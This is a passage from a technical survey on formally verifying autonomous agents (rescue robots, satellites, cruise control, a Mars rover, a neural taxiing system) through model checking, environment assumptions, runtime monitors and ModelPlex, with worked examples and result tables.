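- *A stationary human*: there is a square, call it h, that contains the human at all times.

The deduction then runs as follows.

1. Suppose that the robot at some time believes that it sees a human. By correct sensors, the two are in the same square at that time, so the robot has found the human.
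2. Suppose instead that it never believes this. By the model-checked formula, it eventually believes that it is at h.
3. By correct movement, it is then really at h.
4. The human is stationary and therefore also at h.
5. By correct sensors, the robot now believes that it sees a human. This contradicts the supposition in step 2, so only the case in step 1 is possible, and the robot finds the human.

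If the human can move, step 4 fails. While the robot searches one side of the grid, the human can walk into a square it has already checked. The robot then visits all nine squares, records each one as empty and leaves, even though its sensors and motors are perfect. Everything AJPF proved is still true of this run, including the rule about when the robot may leave.

Writing out the deduction also shows how much of each assumption is necessary. Step 1 fails if the sensors raise false alarms, and step 5 fails if they miss someone. Only half of the assumption about correct movement is necessary, however: when the robot believes that it is at h, it must be there. The robot can sometimes be in a square without believing so. The human also needs to stay put only until the robot arrives. Engineers can therefore try to establish just the weaker versions of these assumptions. Dennis and colleagues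 used the stronger ones, and the Logics Workbench, a theorem prover, carried out the deduction automatically for the small grid.

They then added a second robot that lifts rubble. They used AJPF to show that the searcher sends a message when it believes it has found a human, and that the lifter, if it receives the message, eventually believes that the human is free. These two checks took 18 and 7 seconds. If every message arrives, these results imply that whenever the searcher believes it has found a human, the lifter eventually believes that the human is free. Checking both robots together gave the same conclusion but took 78 seconds.

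In another version, the lifter keeps removing rubble until its sensors report that the area is clear. That report may never come, so AJPF cannot show that the lifter will ever believe the human is free, but it can show that the lifter will at least intend to free the human.

### A satellite that had already passed its tests

The rescue robot program was written as an illustration, but the satellite program came from an engineering project whose developers had not planned for verification. They had tested the program in simulation, using a "gremlin" program to cause hardware faults at chosen moments, and in a laboratory on physical models, which they could push off course by hand.

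Model checking still found cases for which the agent had no suitable plan, such as a report of a broken thruster that arrived after the agent had abandoned a manoeuvre, or a thruster that broke again just after a repair. The developers added plans for these cases. Finding these errors is good evidence for the method, since the program had already been through tests designed to provoke faults, and the errors depended on an order of events that nobody had thought to try.

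The agent's task was to move the satellite to the middle of a line of satellites and keep it there. This is a liveness property, so AJPF could not prove it in an unrestricted environment without assumptions. Dennis and colleagues put the assumptions into the formula, which became "if planning succeeds and the execution of plans succeeds, then eventually the agent believes that it is maintaining its position". AJPF still generated runs in which planning fails, but these could not violate the formula.

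Their results for this and the other programs, all from a dual-core laptop, include the following:

| Property | Percepts supplied | States | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rescue robot believes it can leave only if it believes that it has found the human or that the area is empty, 3 × 3 grid | 1 | 52 | 31 s |
| The same, 6 × 6 grid | 1 | 187 | 14 min 6 s |
| Satellite reaches its position, no thruster faults | 2 | 33 | 12 s |
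| Satellite reaches its position or believes that a thruster is broken | 8 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| Satellite reaches its position despite repairable faults in one thruster | 4 | 2,754 | 9 min 4 s |
| Car accelerates only if it believes that it is safe | 4 | 7,127 | 6 min 57 s |
| Car changes lane only if it believes that it is safe | 7 | 8,366 | 23 min 19 s |

("Reaches its position" is short for the agent's belief that it is maintaining the position.)

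Two percepts allow four combinations per step and eight allow 256, which explains most of the increase from 33 states to 16,609. This growth is called *state explosion*. Checking time depends on more than the number of states. The rescue robot has fewer than four times as many states on the larger grid, but the check takes 27 times as long because the interpreter is slow at working out which squares the robot has not yet checked.

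State explosion also limited what the satellite team could check. They wanted to show that the satellite reaches its position despite repairable faults in any of its three thrusters, but the formula with assumptions for all three was too large. They therefore supplied fault reports for only one thruster, which means the environment in these checks was partly restricted. Their tables show this restriction by listing the percepts included in each check.

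One of the assumptions in the thruster check can also hide an error in the agent. It requires that a broken thruster never leads the agent to abort because of thruster failure, but the agent decides whether to abort, so this is not an assumption about the environment. If the program wrongly aborted after a fault that it could have repaired, the assumption would be false in that run, and AJPF would report no violation. An assumption that the thruster can be repaired would have excluded the cases where repair is impossible without hiding this kind of error.

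### Cruise control and platooning

The cruise-control study builds on a proof by Loos and colleagues (2011), who used a theorem prover to show that cars on a motorway do not collide if their controllers obey certain rules. Under these rules, a moving car that is not a safe distance behind the one in front must brake. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that also has goals, such as driving at the speed limit and returning to the left lane after overtaking. They wanted to show that these additions do not lead the agent to break the rules.

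AJPF proved that the agent accelerates only if it believes `safe`, whatever percepts arrive. It also explored cases in which the driver appears to press both pedals. Dennis and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor could report such cases, even if they seem impossible. The proved property covers only part of the rule. An agent that kept a constant speed when `safe` disappeared would satisfy the property but could still hit the car in front. The program contains a plan to brake in that situation, but fully matching the earlier proof would require a second property showing that the plan always takes effect.

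The agent's proof also takes for granted that other software calculates `safe` correctly. The article itself contains an example of what can go wrong there. Suppose the car behind has speed v and a reaction time of ε. In the worst case it accelerates at a rate A for that time, and then brakes at only b. It covers

v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

before it stops. The formula printed in the article lacks the term εv, the distance the car covers at its original speed during the reaction time. This is probably a copying error, but it has large effects. Take two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that both brake at 5 m/s², with A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.5 s. The full formula requires a gap of more than 21 m, while the printed one accepts anything over 35 cm. AJPF would give the same result with either, because it never looks at how the percept `safe` comes about.

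Timing also needs separate treatment, because AJPF follows the order of events but does not measure the time between them. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, which studies vehicles that follow a leader in a closely spaced line, or platoon. They used AJPF to check the code that decides when a vehicle joins or leaves. For example, they checked that a vehicle does not start to join unless it believes the leader has agreed. To check timing and the platoon as a whole, they built timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and checked these with another tool, Uppaal. The two tools together cover more than either could alone, but the timed automata are simplified models, so the result for the whole platoon also depends on whether they match the code.

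### Decisions without outcomes

Dinh and Holvoet, in *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*, object that most agent verification checks an agent's internal reasoning without considering its environment. For example, such a check could confirm that a car believed it was safe without showing whether it would crash, which is what matters to a passenger.

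Dennis and colleagues accept this limit, but argue that a guarantee about effects would need the same assumptions, hidden in a model instead of stated openly. They add that engineers often already trust the control system and mainly want to know whether the agent decides as a human operator would.

The reply works well for the rescue robot, because anyone can read the three assumptions and ask whether trapped people stay where they are. It works less well for choices inside the Java class, such as when percepts may change, because a reader has to look for them in the description of the method. An explicit assumption can also still be wrong, just as the distance formula was missing a term even though anyone could read it.

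Dinh and Holvoet address this by treating the code that turns measurements into symbols as part of the agent, so that the proof covers it. In their example, the program of a drone that inspects pylons represents the battery level as "ok", "low" or "critical". With this code in the proof, engineers can make assumptions about the charge level itself, rather than about when "low" appears, and check the thresholds together with the decisions. Perception algorithms remain outside the proof, since they are often black boxes.

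This brings the assumptions closer to things that engineers can measure, but it makes the checking harder because a charge level or a distance can take infinitely many values. NuXmv, the model checker Dinh and Holvoet use, handles such values by searching for violations only up to a certain length, so it may miss longer ones. Rounding the values to a limited range of whole numbers allows a complete search, but makes the model less precise.

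### Agents that are neural networks

AJPF works only if the agent has a finite number of states and has beliefs that a checker can read. A neural network that chooses actions directly has no list of beliefs, so its designers have to state requirements in terms of its inputs, its outputs and the state of the environment.

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) studied agents of this kind in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*. The agents' neural networks use the common ReLU function, which returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The environment's state is a list of real numbers. After each action, the environment moves to one of finitely many possible next states, and the network takes the new state as input and selects the next action.

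They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system, whether it must eventually reach a given condition. The proof builds a system that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Two real numbers encode the tape's contents to the left and right of the machine's current position, and each step of the system carries out one of the machine's steps. The system reaches the condition "accept" if and only if the machine halts, and Turing showed that no algorithm can decide, for every machine, whether it halts.

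The result holds even if the environment does all the computation and the agent does nothing, so it is not specific to neural networks. The difficulty comes from feedback between agent and environment over unlimited time, combined with numbers of unlimited precision. A real computer has limited precision and therefore finitely many states, but this helps little, because three 64-bit numbers already have 2¹⁹² combinations.

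Verification becomes decidable if it covers only the first k steps. Akintunde and colleagues showed that checking *bounded safety*, which means that no unsafe state occurs within k steps, is coNP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm once found, but every known method for ruling out violations can take exponential time. For a richer language for stating properties, which can combine "on some path" with "on every path", they proved an upper bound of coNExpTime, meaning that confirming a violation may itself take exponential time. They also showed that this problem is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

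Their algorithm translates the network and k steps of the environment into linear constraints, with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU that records whether its input is positive. A standard optimisation program looks for a solution, which would be a violation. They tried this on a system that advises pilots once a second to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The system consists of nine small networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 units. The pilot may react to advice with one of three accelerations, so k seconds produce 3ᵏ separate problems.

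The test starts 25 seconds before the two aircraft meet horizontally, with the pilot's aircraft about 130 feet above the other and descending towards it. The algorithm checks whether the vertical distance is still more than 100 feet after k seconds. At an initial descent rate of 22.5 feet per second, it found a run in which the distance was under 98 feet after three seconds, although the system had advised a climb each time. At 19.5 feet per second, it found no violation for any k up to 6. The fastest version, with eight processes in parallel, took 0.6 seconds for k = 1 and 797 seconds for k = 6. Covering all 25 seconds this way would mean solving about 850 billion problems.

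A neural agent is easier to check when its environment is unrestricted. The networks in this study have no memory, so if any input can follow any other, each step can be checked on its own. A requirement such as "never advise a descent when the other aircraft is just below" can then be verified by checking a single step. This one-step check is still coNP-hard in general, and it cannot show that the aircraft stay apart, because that depends on how each piece of advice changes the next input.

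The undecidability is a mathematical theorem, so nothing since 2020 can have removed it. Faster computers and solvers can make it possible to check more steps, but with this algorithm each further second still triples the number of problems. The nine networks together have about 17,500 parameters, while large language models have hundreds of billions. Designers who want to check the decisions exhaustively can instead use the network only to supply percepts to a symbolic agent. AJPF can then check the agent against every percept the network might supply, and the network's accuracy becomes one more assumption about the environment that has to be checked.

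## One description of the environment for both proof and monitoring

Checking some agents against every combination of percepts takes too long, and other agents are safe only if certain combinations never occur. In both cases designers can use a *structured environment*, an environment model that leaves out the percept sequences their assumptions exclude. For example, if they assume that drivers never press both pedals at once, the model checker never generates that case, so it misses any fault in the agent that appears only then.

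Ferrando and colleagues reduce this danger in their cruise-control study by having engineers write the assumptions only once. Software then translates them into both a structured environment for the model checker AJPF and a *monitor*, a program that reads the trace during a run and reports the first event that breaks an assumption. The monitor works with a simulator or a physical vehicle.

### Three kinds of constraint

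Engineers write the assumptions in a small language called EAASL (Environment Assumptions for Autonomous Systems Language). An EAASL file names the agent, lists its percepts and actions, and then lists constraints. A file without constraints describes the unrestricted environment. The constraints use the word "believes", but they are about the percepts that the environment sends. There are three kinds:

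- A *when* constraint allows one percept only while another is present (or absent). `when car believes driver_accelerates it believes safe` means that drivers accelerate only if it is safe.
- A *before* constraint fixes an order. `car believes driver_accelerates before believing at_speed_limit` means that the driver must have accelerated at some earlier time. The driver need not still be accelerating when the car reaches the limit.
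- A *cause* constraint ties a percept to an action. For a rover with a camera mast, `the action control_mast(open) causes curiosity to believe mast(open)` means that the command to open the mast always works.

The cruise-control file contains the first two of these examples. Of the 16 possible combinations of percepts, the *when* constraint removes the four that contain `driver_accelerates` without `safe`. Until the driver has accelerated once, the *before* constraint also removes every combination with `at_speed_limit`, which leaves six.

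The *before* constraint is a doubtful assumption. Ferrando and colleagues justify it by saying that a car has to accelerate to reach its speed limit. But `driver_accelerates` refers to the human driver, and the agent can bring the car up to the limit by itself. The structured environment therefore leaves out the runs in which it does so, and a monitor in a real car should report a violation the first time this happens.

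All three kinds of constraint are safety properties, so a monitor can detect a violation. An assumption that the mast eventually opens would be a liveness property, and a monitor could never detect a violation of it. The *cause* constraint avoids this problem by requiring the percept to arrive before the agent's next action.

### Stepping through a trace expression

A compiler turns the EAASL file into a *trace expression*, a formula that denotes a set of allowed event sequences. In this study an event is the arrival of a percept, the withdrawal of a percept, or an action by the agent. The formulas use the following notation:

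- ε is the empty sequence;
- θ : τ means an event of type θ, followed by a sequence that τ allows;
- τ₁ · τ₂ means a sequence from τ₁, followed by one from τ₂;
- τ₁ ∨ τ₂ means a sequence that at least one of the two allows, and τ₁ ∧ τ₂ one that both allow;
- τ₁ | τ₂ means a sequence from each, interleaved in any order;
- θ ≫ τ means that τ applies only to events of type θ, and that all other events can occur freely.

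An expression may refer to itself, so it can describe endless runs. In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, engineers had to write these expressions by hand. People without training in formal verification found this hard, which led to the development of EAASL.

For the *when* constraint on the car, write +s and −s for the arrival and withdrawal of `safe`, and +d and −d for those of `driver_accelerates`. In slightly simplified form, the compiler produces three expressions:

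W₁ = (+s : W₂) ∨ (−s : W₁) ∨ (−d : W₁)

W₂ = (+d : W₃) ∨ (−s : W₁) ∨ (+s : W₂) ∨ (−d : W₂)

W₃ = (−d : W₂) ∨ (+s : W₃) ∨ (+d : W₃)

W₁ applies when neither percept is present, W₂ when only `safe` is, and W₃ when both are. A filter removes all other events. The monitor keeps the current expression in memory, and when an event arrives it looks for an alternative that begins with that event:

| Event | Current expression | Next expression |
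|---|---|---|
| `safe` arrives | W₁ | W₂ |
| The agent accelerates | W₂ | W₂ (the filter removes the event) |
| `driver_accelerates` arrives | W₂ | W₃ |
| `driver_accelerates` disappears | W₃ | W₂ |
| `safe` disappears | W₂ | W₁ |
| `driver_accelerates` arrives | W₁ | none: the monitor reports a violation |

No alternative in W₁ begins with +d, so the monitor rejects the last event. The expressions EAASL produces never grow during a run, so the time per event does not depend on the run's length.

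Trace expressions can also describe patterns that ordinary temporal logic cannot, such as a rover unloading exactly as many soil samples as it has collected. EAASL cannot yet express this constraint, and a model checker could use only an over-approximation of it.

### Two translations of the same text

To build the structured environment, the software lists every set of percepts that satisfies the *when* constraints and generates a Java class that picks one set at each step. AJPF then tries all possible picks. For each *before* constraint, the class records whether the earlier percept has appeared. For each *cause* constraint, it checks the agent's last action and skips the sets that lack the required percept.

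Nobody has proved that this Java class and the monitor allow the same behaviour. Ferrando and colleagues leave that proof to future work. It is needed because the class replaces all percepts at once, while the monitor receives one change at a time.

Suppose a driver is accelerating, and between two polls the car ahead slows down and the driver lifts their foot off the accelerator, so both `safe` and `driver_accelerates` disappear. The Java class allows this change. The monitor accepts it if `driver_accelerates` disappears first, but falsely reports a violation if `safe` disappears first, because no alternative in W₃ begins with −s.

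The *before* constraint has the opposite, worse problem. The monitor accepts a rare case that the proof doesn't cover, so no alarm would reveal the gap. Suppose that between two polls, the driver accelerates for the first time and the car reaches its speed limit. The monitor accepts the two percepts in that order. But the Java class never sends `at_speed_limit` until an earlier poll has contained `driver_accelerates`, so AJPF never checks how the agent reacts when both first appear in the same poll. This may be harmless.

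### The car that passed the proof and crashed

Ferrando and colleagues checked the following property of the cruise control:

□(**B** safe → □◇(**B** safe ∨ **B** braking)).

Once the car has believed that it is safe, it will always eventually believe that it is safe or that it is braking. The initial belief is necessary because the agent brakes when `safe` disappears, so a car that had never received `safe` would not brake.

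| Environment | States | Time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unrestricted | 7,378 | 12 min 7 s |
| Structured, with both constraints | 2,947 | 4 min 33 s |

The figures for the unrestricted environment were the same whether the Java class was written by hand or generated from a file without constraints, so the translation adds no overhead. With the constraints, the check needed about 40% of the states and 38% of the time it needed without them.

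For this agent, the constraints shorten verification by only a few minutes. The property holds whatever percepts arrive, so a driver who breaks the assumptions cannot make it false. The unrestricted result is the better one to rely on, because it takes only twelve minutes to obtain and needs no monitor.

The constraints matter much more for a modified agent. The original agent accelerates on the driver's command only if that is safe, and it brakes in unsafe conditions even if the driver is accelerating. Ferrando and colleagues thought a car should not override its driver, so they removed these restrictions. The property is then false in the unrestricted environment, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation can prevent the car from ever braking. In the structured environment drivers never do this, and AJPF proved the property.

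They then ran the modified agent in their motorway simulator and found that they could crash the car by accelerating in unsafe conditions. When they accelerated unsafely, the monitor reported that it could not accept `driver_accelerates` and printed the current expression, W₁.

This experiment is the most informative in the study because the same program passed an exhaustive check and still crashed, and the monitor identified the broken assumption that explained how both could happen. But it was an easy test for the monitor, because Ferrando and colleagues knew which assumption they would break. Real drivers also break this assumption often, for instance whenever they misjudge a gap.

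The monitor did not prevent the crash, and the experiment included nothing that could have acted on the monitor's report. According to the 2018 paper, if an alarm occurs during testing, engineers should revise the assumption, generate a new environment, repeat the proof and monitor again. If it occurs after deployment, the system should hand control to a human, switch to a failsafe, or reason about whether it is still safe.

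Neither recommendation is easy to apply to this crash. If engineers drop the assumption, the property is false again, so they have to change the agent, probably by restoring the rule they removed. Handing control to a human does not help when the human is accelerating. A failsafe that brakes would help, but it would override the driver. After the alarm, the designers therefore have to decide again whether a car may override its driver, and no choice of environment assumptions can settle that.

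The monitor does not distinguish harmless violations from dangerous ones. Ferrando and colleagues mention a driver who presses both pedals, which might not cause a crash, and leave the distinction to later research.

### A simulated Mars rover

Controllers on Earth make most of the decisions for NASA's Curiosity rover on Mars. Ferrando and colleagues gave a simulated Curiosity its own agent. The simulation uses the Robot Operating System (ROS), a set of software libraries that a robot's programs use to exchange messages, and Gazebo, a three-dimensional simulator. The agent patrols four waypoints, a to d, and opens and closes the rover's arm and camera mast on the way.

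The agent has eight percepts, so an unrestricted environment can send 256 combinations at each step. AJPF ran out of memory on it. The EAASL file adds nine constraints:

- three *before* constraints: the wheels, mast and arm must each report that they are ready before the rover can report a completed movement;
- two *when* constraints: neither the mast nor the arm is open and closed at once;
- four *cause* constraints: commands to open or close the mast or the arm always work.

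The *when* constraints alone reduce the 256 combinations to 144. With all nine constraints, AJPF finished in 51 seconds after exploring 10,438 states. It reported that whenever the rover believes it is patrolling *a* with its mast open and its arm closed, it eventually believes it is patrolling *b* with its mast closed and its arm open.

It is not clear why this property holds. The agent leaves `a` only after it has received `movement_completed`, and none of the nine constraints requires that percept to arrive. There should therefore be runs in which the rover waits at `a` forever, violating the property. If the result is correct, something else in the generated class or in the checker must exclude those runs. That would be an additional assumption, which the monitor does not check because it is not in the file.

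To test the monitor, Ferrando and colleagues made the simulated mast fail. The agent sent the command to open it but never received the percept `mast(open)`. The monitor reported a violation only when the agent issued its next action, a command to turn right, because until then the percept could still have arrived. If the agent had only waited for the mast, the monitor would not have reported a violation. A mast that opens correctly but slowly would also cause an alarm if the agent acts before it has finished, because the constraint specifies the order of events but sets no time limit.

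In the trace expression printed for the rover, one line of the part about the mast mistakenly refers to `safe` and `driver_accelerates`, which are percepts of the car. A monitor built from the printed version would reject the first report about the mast after it had closed. The actual program presumably differs, but the error shows that the description of the environment needs checking as well.

The monitor took an average of 0.5 milliseconds per event for the car and 0.68 for the rover, on traces of up to 500 events. A car at 30 m/s travels 1.5 cm in half a millisecond, so the monitor is fast enough. Memory use hardly changed. Ferrando and colleagues ran these tests on a PC with a 2.8 GHz processor and 16 GB of memory, but they take the results as evidence that a monitor also suits a rover with limited resources.

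### Errors the monitor cannot detect

The monitor reads only the percepts that the agent receives. If a radar consistently overestimates the distance to the car ahead, `safe` stays present even when the gap is too small. When the driver accelerates, the monitor finds `driver_accelerates` together with `safe`, as the constraint requires, so it raises no alarm and the car may crash. Similarly, a faulty switch that reports an open mast would satisfy the *cause* constraint while the mast stays shut.

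EAASL also cannot express an assumption about something that produces no percept. The proof about the search-and-rescue robot relied on the trapped person staying in one place. If the person moved to another square out of the robot's sight, the robot's trace would contain no event showing the move, so no monitor of this kind could detect it.

Ferrando and colleagues write that as long as the monitor finds no violation, "we will know that the real system is holding to our expectations". This is true only of the percepts and only up to the present. For example, a driver who has never accelerated in unsafe conditions may still do so later.

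### Different tools for different parts of the rover

Evidence about the sensors and motors has to come from checks on the software around the agent. Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) split this work between several tools in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*. Their simulated rover visits three waypoints from a starting point. It should skip a waypoint where radiation is high and not open its mast or arm in strong wind.

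| Part of the system | Tool | Example of a property |
|---|---|---|
| Agent program | AJPF | After the command to move to A, the rover eventually believes that it is at A |
| Agent's response to sensor data | Dafny, a program verifier | The agent selects no action until wheels, arm and mast are ready |
| Messages between the agent and the software for wheels, arm and mast | FDR4, a model checker for communicating processes | A request to the arm eventually gets a result |
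| Sensor data during a run | ROSMonitoring, a monitoring tool for ROS | If wind and radiation are both below 5, the environment counts as "fine" |

Each tool does something the others cannot. AJPF works only on agent programs, so it cannot check the messages. The remaining software is in C++ and Python, and Cardoso and colleagues considered it infeasible to verify that code directly, so they applied Dafny and FDR4 to models of it. They then used ROSMonitoring to check whether the assumptions in the Dafny model held while the simulation ran.

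The results support one another but do not together form a proof about the rover. The conclusion from AJPF that the rover eventually believes it is at A depends on the environment reporting its arrival. The FDR4 check helps by showing that every request gets a result, but that result may be that the movement failed. Cardoso and colleagues leave it to future work to connect the results.

The property about wind and radiation is also weaker than it looks. It requires the software to report "fine" when both values are low, so a program that always reported "fine" would satisfy it, even though the dangerous error is to report "fine" when either value is high. The paper prints only examples of its conditions, so the full model may also rule out that error.

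ROSMonitoring places its monitors between the programs that exchange messages, so the messages have to pass through them. The monitors can therefore act on a violation as well as report it. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) is about both monitoring and enforcement for actions in ROS 2, the newer version of ROS.

### When the monitor misses an event

So far the monitor has received every event. If the message that the mast is open gets lost, the monitor reports the same violation as it would for a broken mast. Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi (2026) address lost messages in *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* by attaching probabilities to the events that an expression allows. When the monitor misses an event, it keeps every possible explanation.

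In the paper's example, a rover on Mars receives a message from Earth every 30 minutes. While the rover acts autonomously, the message is a "ping" with probability 90%, an order to go at maximum speed with 5%, an order to stop with 3%, and an order to go at low speed with 2%. Suppose one message gets lost, and the next one is "keep", which tells the rover to stay in its current mode. The protocol does not allow "keep" in autonomous mode, so if everyone followed the protocol, the lost message cannot have been a ping, and the monitor rules out that explanation.

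Three explanations remain, with probabilities of 5%, 3% and 2%. In one version of the method, the monitor does not scale these up to total 100%. The missing 90% represents the possibility that the lost message was a ping and that "keep" broke the protocol.

The method has two limitations. Each lost message in this example multiplies the number of explanations by four, so five in a row leave 1,024. The method also requires the number of missed events. This is easy to work out when a message is due every half hour, but `safe` can appear or disappear at any time, and nothing indicates that the monitor has missed the change. Ancona and colleagues have written a prototype and plan experiments in real settings.

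Even a monitor that misses nothing checks only the assumptions someone has written down. *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) quotes the view that specifying what to monitor is the biggest bottleneck in applying run-time verification. EAASL makes assumptions easier to write, but engineers still have to think of them unless an algorithm derives them, as in the taxiway study by Păsăreanu and colleagues.

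## Computing the needed assumption and monitoring it in a running system

Engineers who write assumptions by hand can forget one, as with the lorry round the bend, or assume more than the proof needs, as Dennis and colleagues did for the movement of the rescue robot. If the agent and its environment are simple enough to model with finitely many states, a program can compute the assumption instead.

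### The weakest assumption

The *weakest assumption* is the least restrictive condition on the environment under which the agent meets its property. Păsăreanu and colleagues define it as the condition A such that, for every environment E,

> M running with E satisfies P if and only if E satisfies A.

The "if" half is the guarantee ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩. The "only if" half adds that every environment that breaks A can lead to a violation of P. Hand-written assumptions usually don't satisfy the "only if" half. For example, the braking car's designers assumed a deceleration of at least 5 m/s² and a sensor error of up to 2 m. A car with a perfect sensor and a deceleration of 4.8 m/s² breaks that assumption but still stops with about 30 cm to spare.

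A small example shows how the algorithm works. One car follows another, and at each step a sensor reports either "safe" or "unsafe". The agent accelerates on "safe" and brakes on "unsafe". The gap between the cars is wide, narrow or zero, and it starts wide. As in the taxiway study, M contains the agent and the motion of the vehicles, and only the sensor belongs to the environment.

| Current gap | Next gap after "safe" | Next gap after "unsafe" |
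|---|---|---|
| Wide | Wide or narrow | Wide |
| Narrow | Narrow or zero | Wide |

After "safe", the gap stays the same if the car ahead accelerates too, and shrinks if it does not. The algorithm then computes the assumption as follows:

1. *Compose the system with the property.* The property is that the cars never collide, so a gap of zero becomes an error state.
2. *Hide the events that the assumption may not mention.* Suppose that it may mention only the sensor's reports. The gap and the agent's commands are then hidden.
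3. *Move the error back.* If the sensor reports "safe" when the gap is narrow, a collision can follow before the next report. That report was the sensor's last chance to prevent it, so the algorithm treats the report itself as the error.
4. *Track every gap that fits the reports so far.* At the start the only possibility is {wide}, and "unsafe" leaves it unchanged. After "safe" the possibilities are {wide, narrow}. From there "unsafe" leads back to {wide}, but a second "safe" could cause a collision. The algorithm treats a set of possibilities as an error if any member is one.
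5. *Remove the error.* What remains is a machine with two states, {wide} and {wide, narrow}, that forbids "safe" in the second state.

(Between steps 4 and 5, the algorithm also permits any report that M would never read at that point, because such a report cannot do harm. The example has none.)

The computed assumption, that the sensor never reports "safe" twice in a row, is very strict. When the car ahead keeps accelerating, the gap stays wide and a perfect sensor reports "safe" every time, which breaks the assumption at the second step. If the assumption may also refer to the true gap, the algorithm produces the much more reasonable condition that the sensor must report "unsafe" when the gap is narrow. An assumption is therefore the weakest only relative to the events it may refer to. Păsăreanu and colleagues show that removing events can only make it more restrictive, and that sometimes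 no assumption about the remaining events is enough.

### An aircraft on a taxiway

In the taxiing study, the black box consists of a camera, a neural network called TaxiNet and everything that affects the images, such as the weather. From each image, the 24-layer network estimates the aircraft's heading angle and its distance from the centre line. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and turn no more than 35° away from it.

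Păsăreanu and colleagues first checked the controller with perfect estimates and found no errors. They then allowed the estimates to be arbitrarily wrong and computed which sequences of them are safe. For this they divided the headings into three ranges and the distances into between three and 101. The computation ran on a MacBook Air:

| Possible estimates | States of controller and aircraft | States of the assumption | Time |
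|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 45 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 s |
| 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 s |

The size of the network does not affect these figures, because the algorithm does not examine the network's internals. But the assumption is small partly because the aircraft model is simple. The modelled aircraft starts on the centre line and moves exactly as commanded, so the past estimates determine where it is. The smallest assumption has seven states, one for each combination of position and heading that the aircraft can safely reach.

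A network that outputs "on the centre line, pointing straight" for every image always satisfies the assumption, because the modelled aircraft then rolls straight ahead. But a real aircraft in a crosswind could drift off the taxiway without triggering an alarm. The computed assumption is the weakest one for the modelled aircraft, so someone still has to check that the real aircraft moves as the model does.

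The algorithm can also produce requirements for the network. Suppose the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing further right. Only a left turn keeps it on the taxiway, and three of the nine possible estimates lead the controller to turn left. The requirement therefore allows the network to give any of these three, although two of them are wrong. Engineers can test the network against such requirements image by image, and the study's industrial partner uses them to decide what to require of the network.

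Since nobody can prove that the camera and the network satisfy the assumption, Păsăreanu and colleagues propose monitoring it. The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, so it uses the version of the assumption that mentions only estimates. If the next estimate violates this assumption, the system aborts. A model checker confirmed that the modelled aircraft with this monitor never breaks either safety rule.

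However, the monitor may stop the aircraft often. The probability that it has done so approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly with a more accurate network. The error rates published for the model with nine estimates imply that an aircraft on the centre line and pointing straight receives an unnecessary command to turn 34% of the time. The probability that the monitor has stopped this aircraft by the second estimate is about 8%. An aircraft can usually stop safely on a taxiway, but not after take-off.

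### Estimating how often the network is wrong

The error rates come from companion work. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images for which the true position was known and counted its estimates. For the heading they found:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
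|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101 images) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A probabilistic model checker can use these figures to calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Because the figures are estimates from a sample, a second tool computes a confidence interval for that probability.

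They also added a guard that checks each image against rules extracted from the network, hypothesizing that the network is more accurate when the rules hold. In the test set, 82.1% of the images passed. When an image fails, the system takes another one, and after a set number of failures it aborts. With a limit of three, the model gives a probability of 0.179³, or about 0.6%, that all three fail. This calculation assumes that images fail independently, but a dirty lens or a low sun would spoil many images in a row, so the real probability could be far higher.

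The whole analysis also assumes that images in operation follow the same distribution as the test images. This environment assumption is harder to monitor than one about a sequence of estimates, because no single image can violate it.

### ModelPlex

The taxiing model represents motion in coarse steps, but real vehicles move continuously. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) starts from a proof about a model that combines a controller's choices with differential equations for the motion. From this proof, a theorem prover derives arithmetic conditions that can be checked while the system runs, and proves them correct. The controller in the real system need not be verified, because each of its decisions is checked against these conditions.

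The running example is a water tank that must not overflow. The controller chooses the inflow at least every ε seconds. If the tank has a capacity of m litres and currently holds x, the inflow may be at most (m − x)/ε, so that the tank cannot overflow before the next decision.

The same reasoning works for a car that approaches a stationary obstacle. Let d be the distance to the obstacle and v the speed. At least every ε seconds the controller chooses an acceleration a, which is negative for braking and never below −B, where B is the full braking power. The derivation goes like this:

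1. The car can still stop in time if v²/2B ≤ d. The proof has to show that this remains true after every step.
2. After t seconds, the speed is v + at and the car has covered vt + at²/2.
3. The car can therefore still stop if d ≥ vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/2B.
4. While the car is moving, the right-hand side never decreases as t grows, so it is enough to check the longest possible step, t = ε.

This gives the condition that every decision must meet:

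d ≥ vε + aε²/2 + (v + aε)²/2B.

For v = 20 m/s, ε = 0.5 s and B = 5 m/s², a car needs 50 m if it holds its speed and about 54 m if it accelerates at 2 m/s². At 52 m, the monitor would let the car keep its speed but reject a command to accelerate. The fallback is full braking (a = −B), which makes the right-hand side in step 3 equal to v²/2B for every t. So if the car could stop in time before the fallback began, it still can.

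A second condition compares the motion itself with the model. If v⁺ and d⁺ are the speed and distance measured t seconds later, then t may be at most ε, and

v⁺ = v + at and d − d⁺ = (v + v⁺)t/2.

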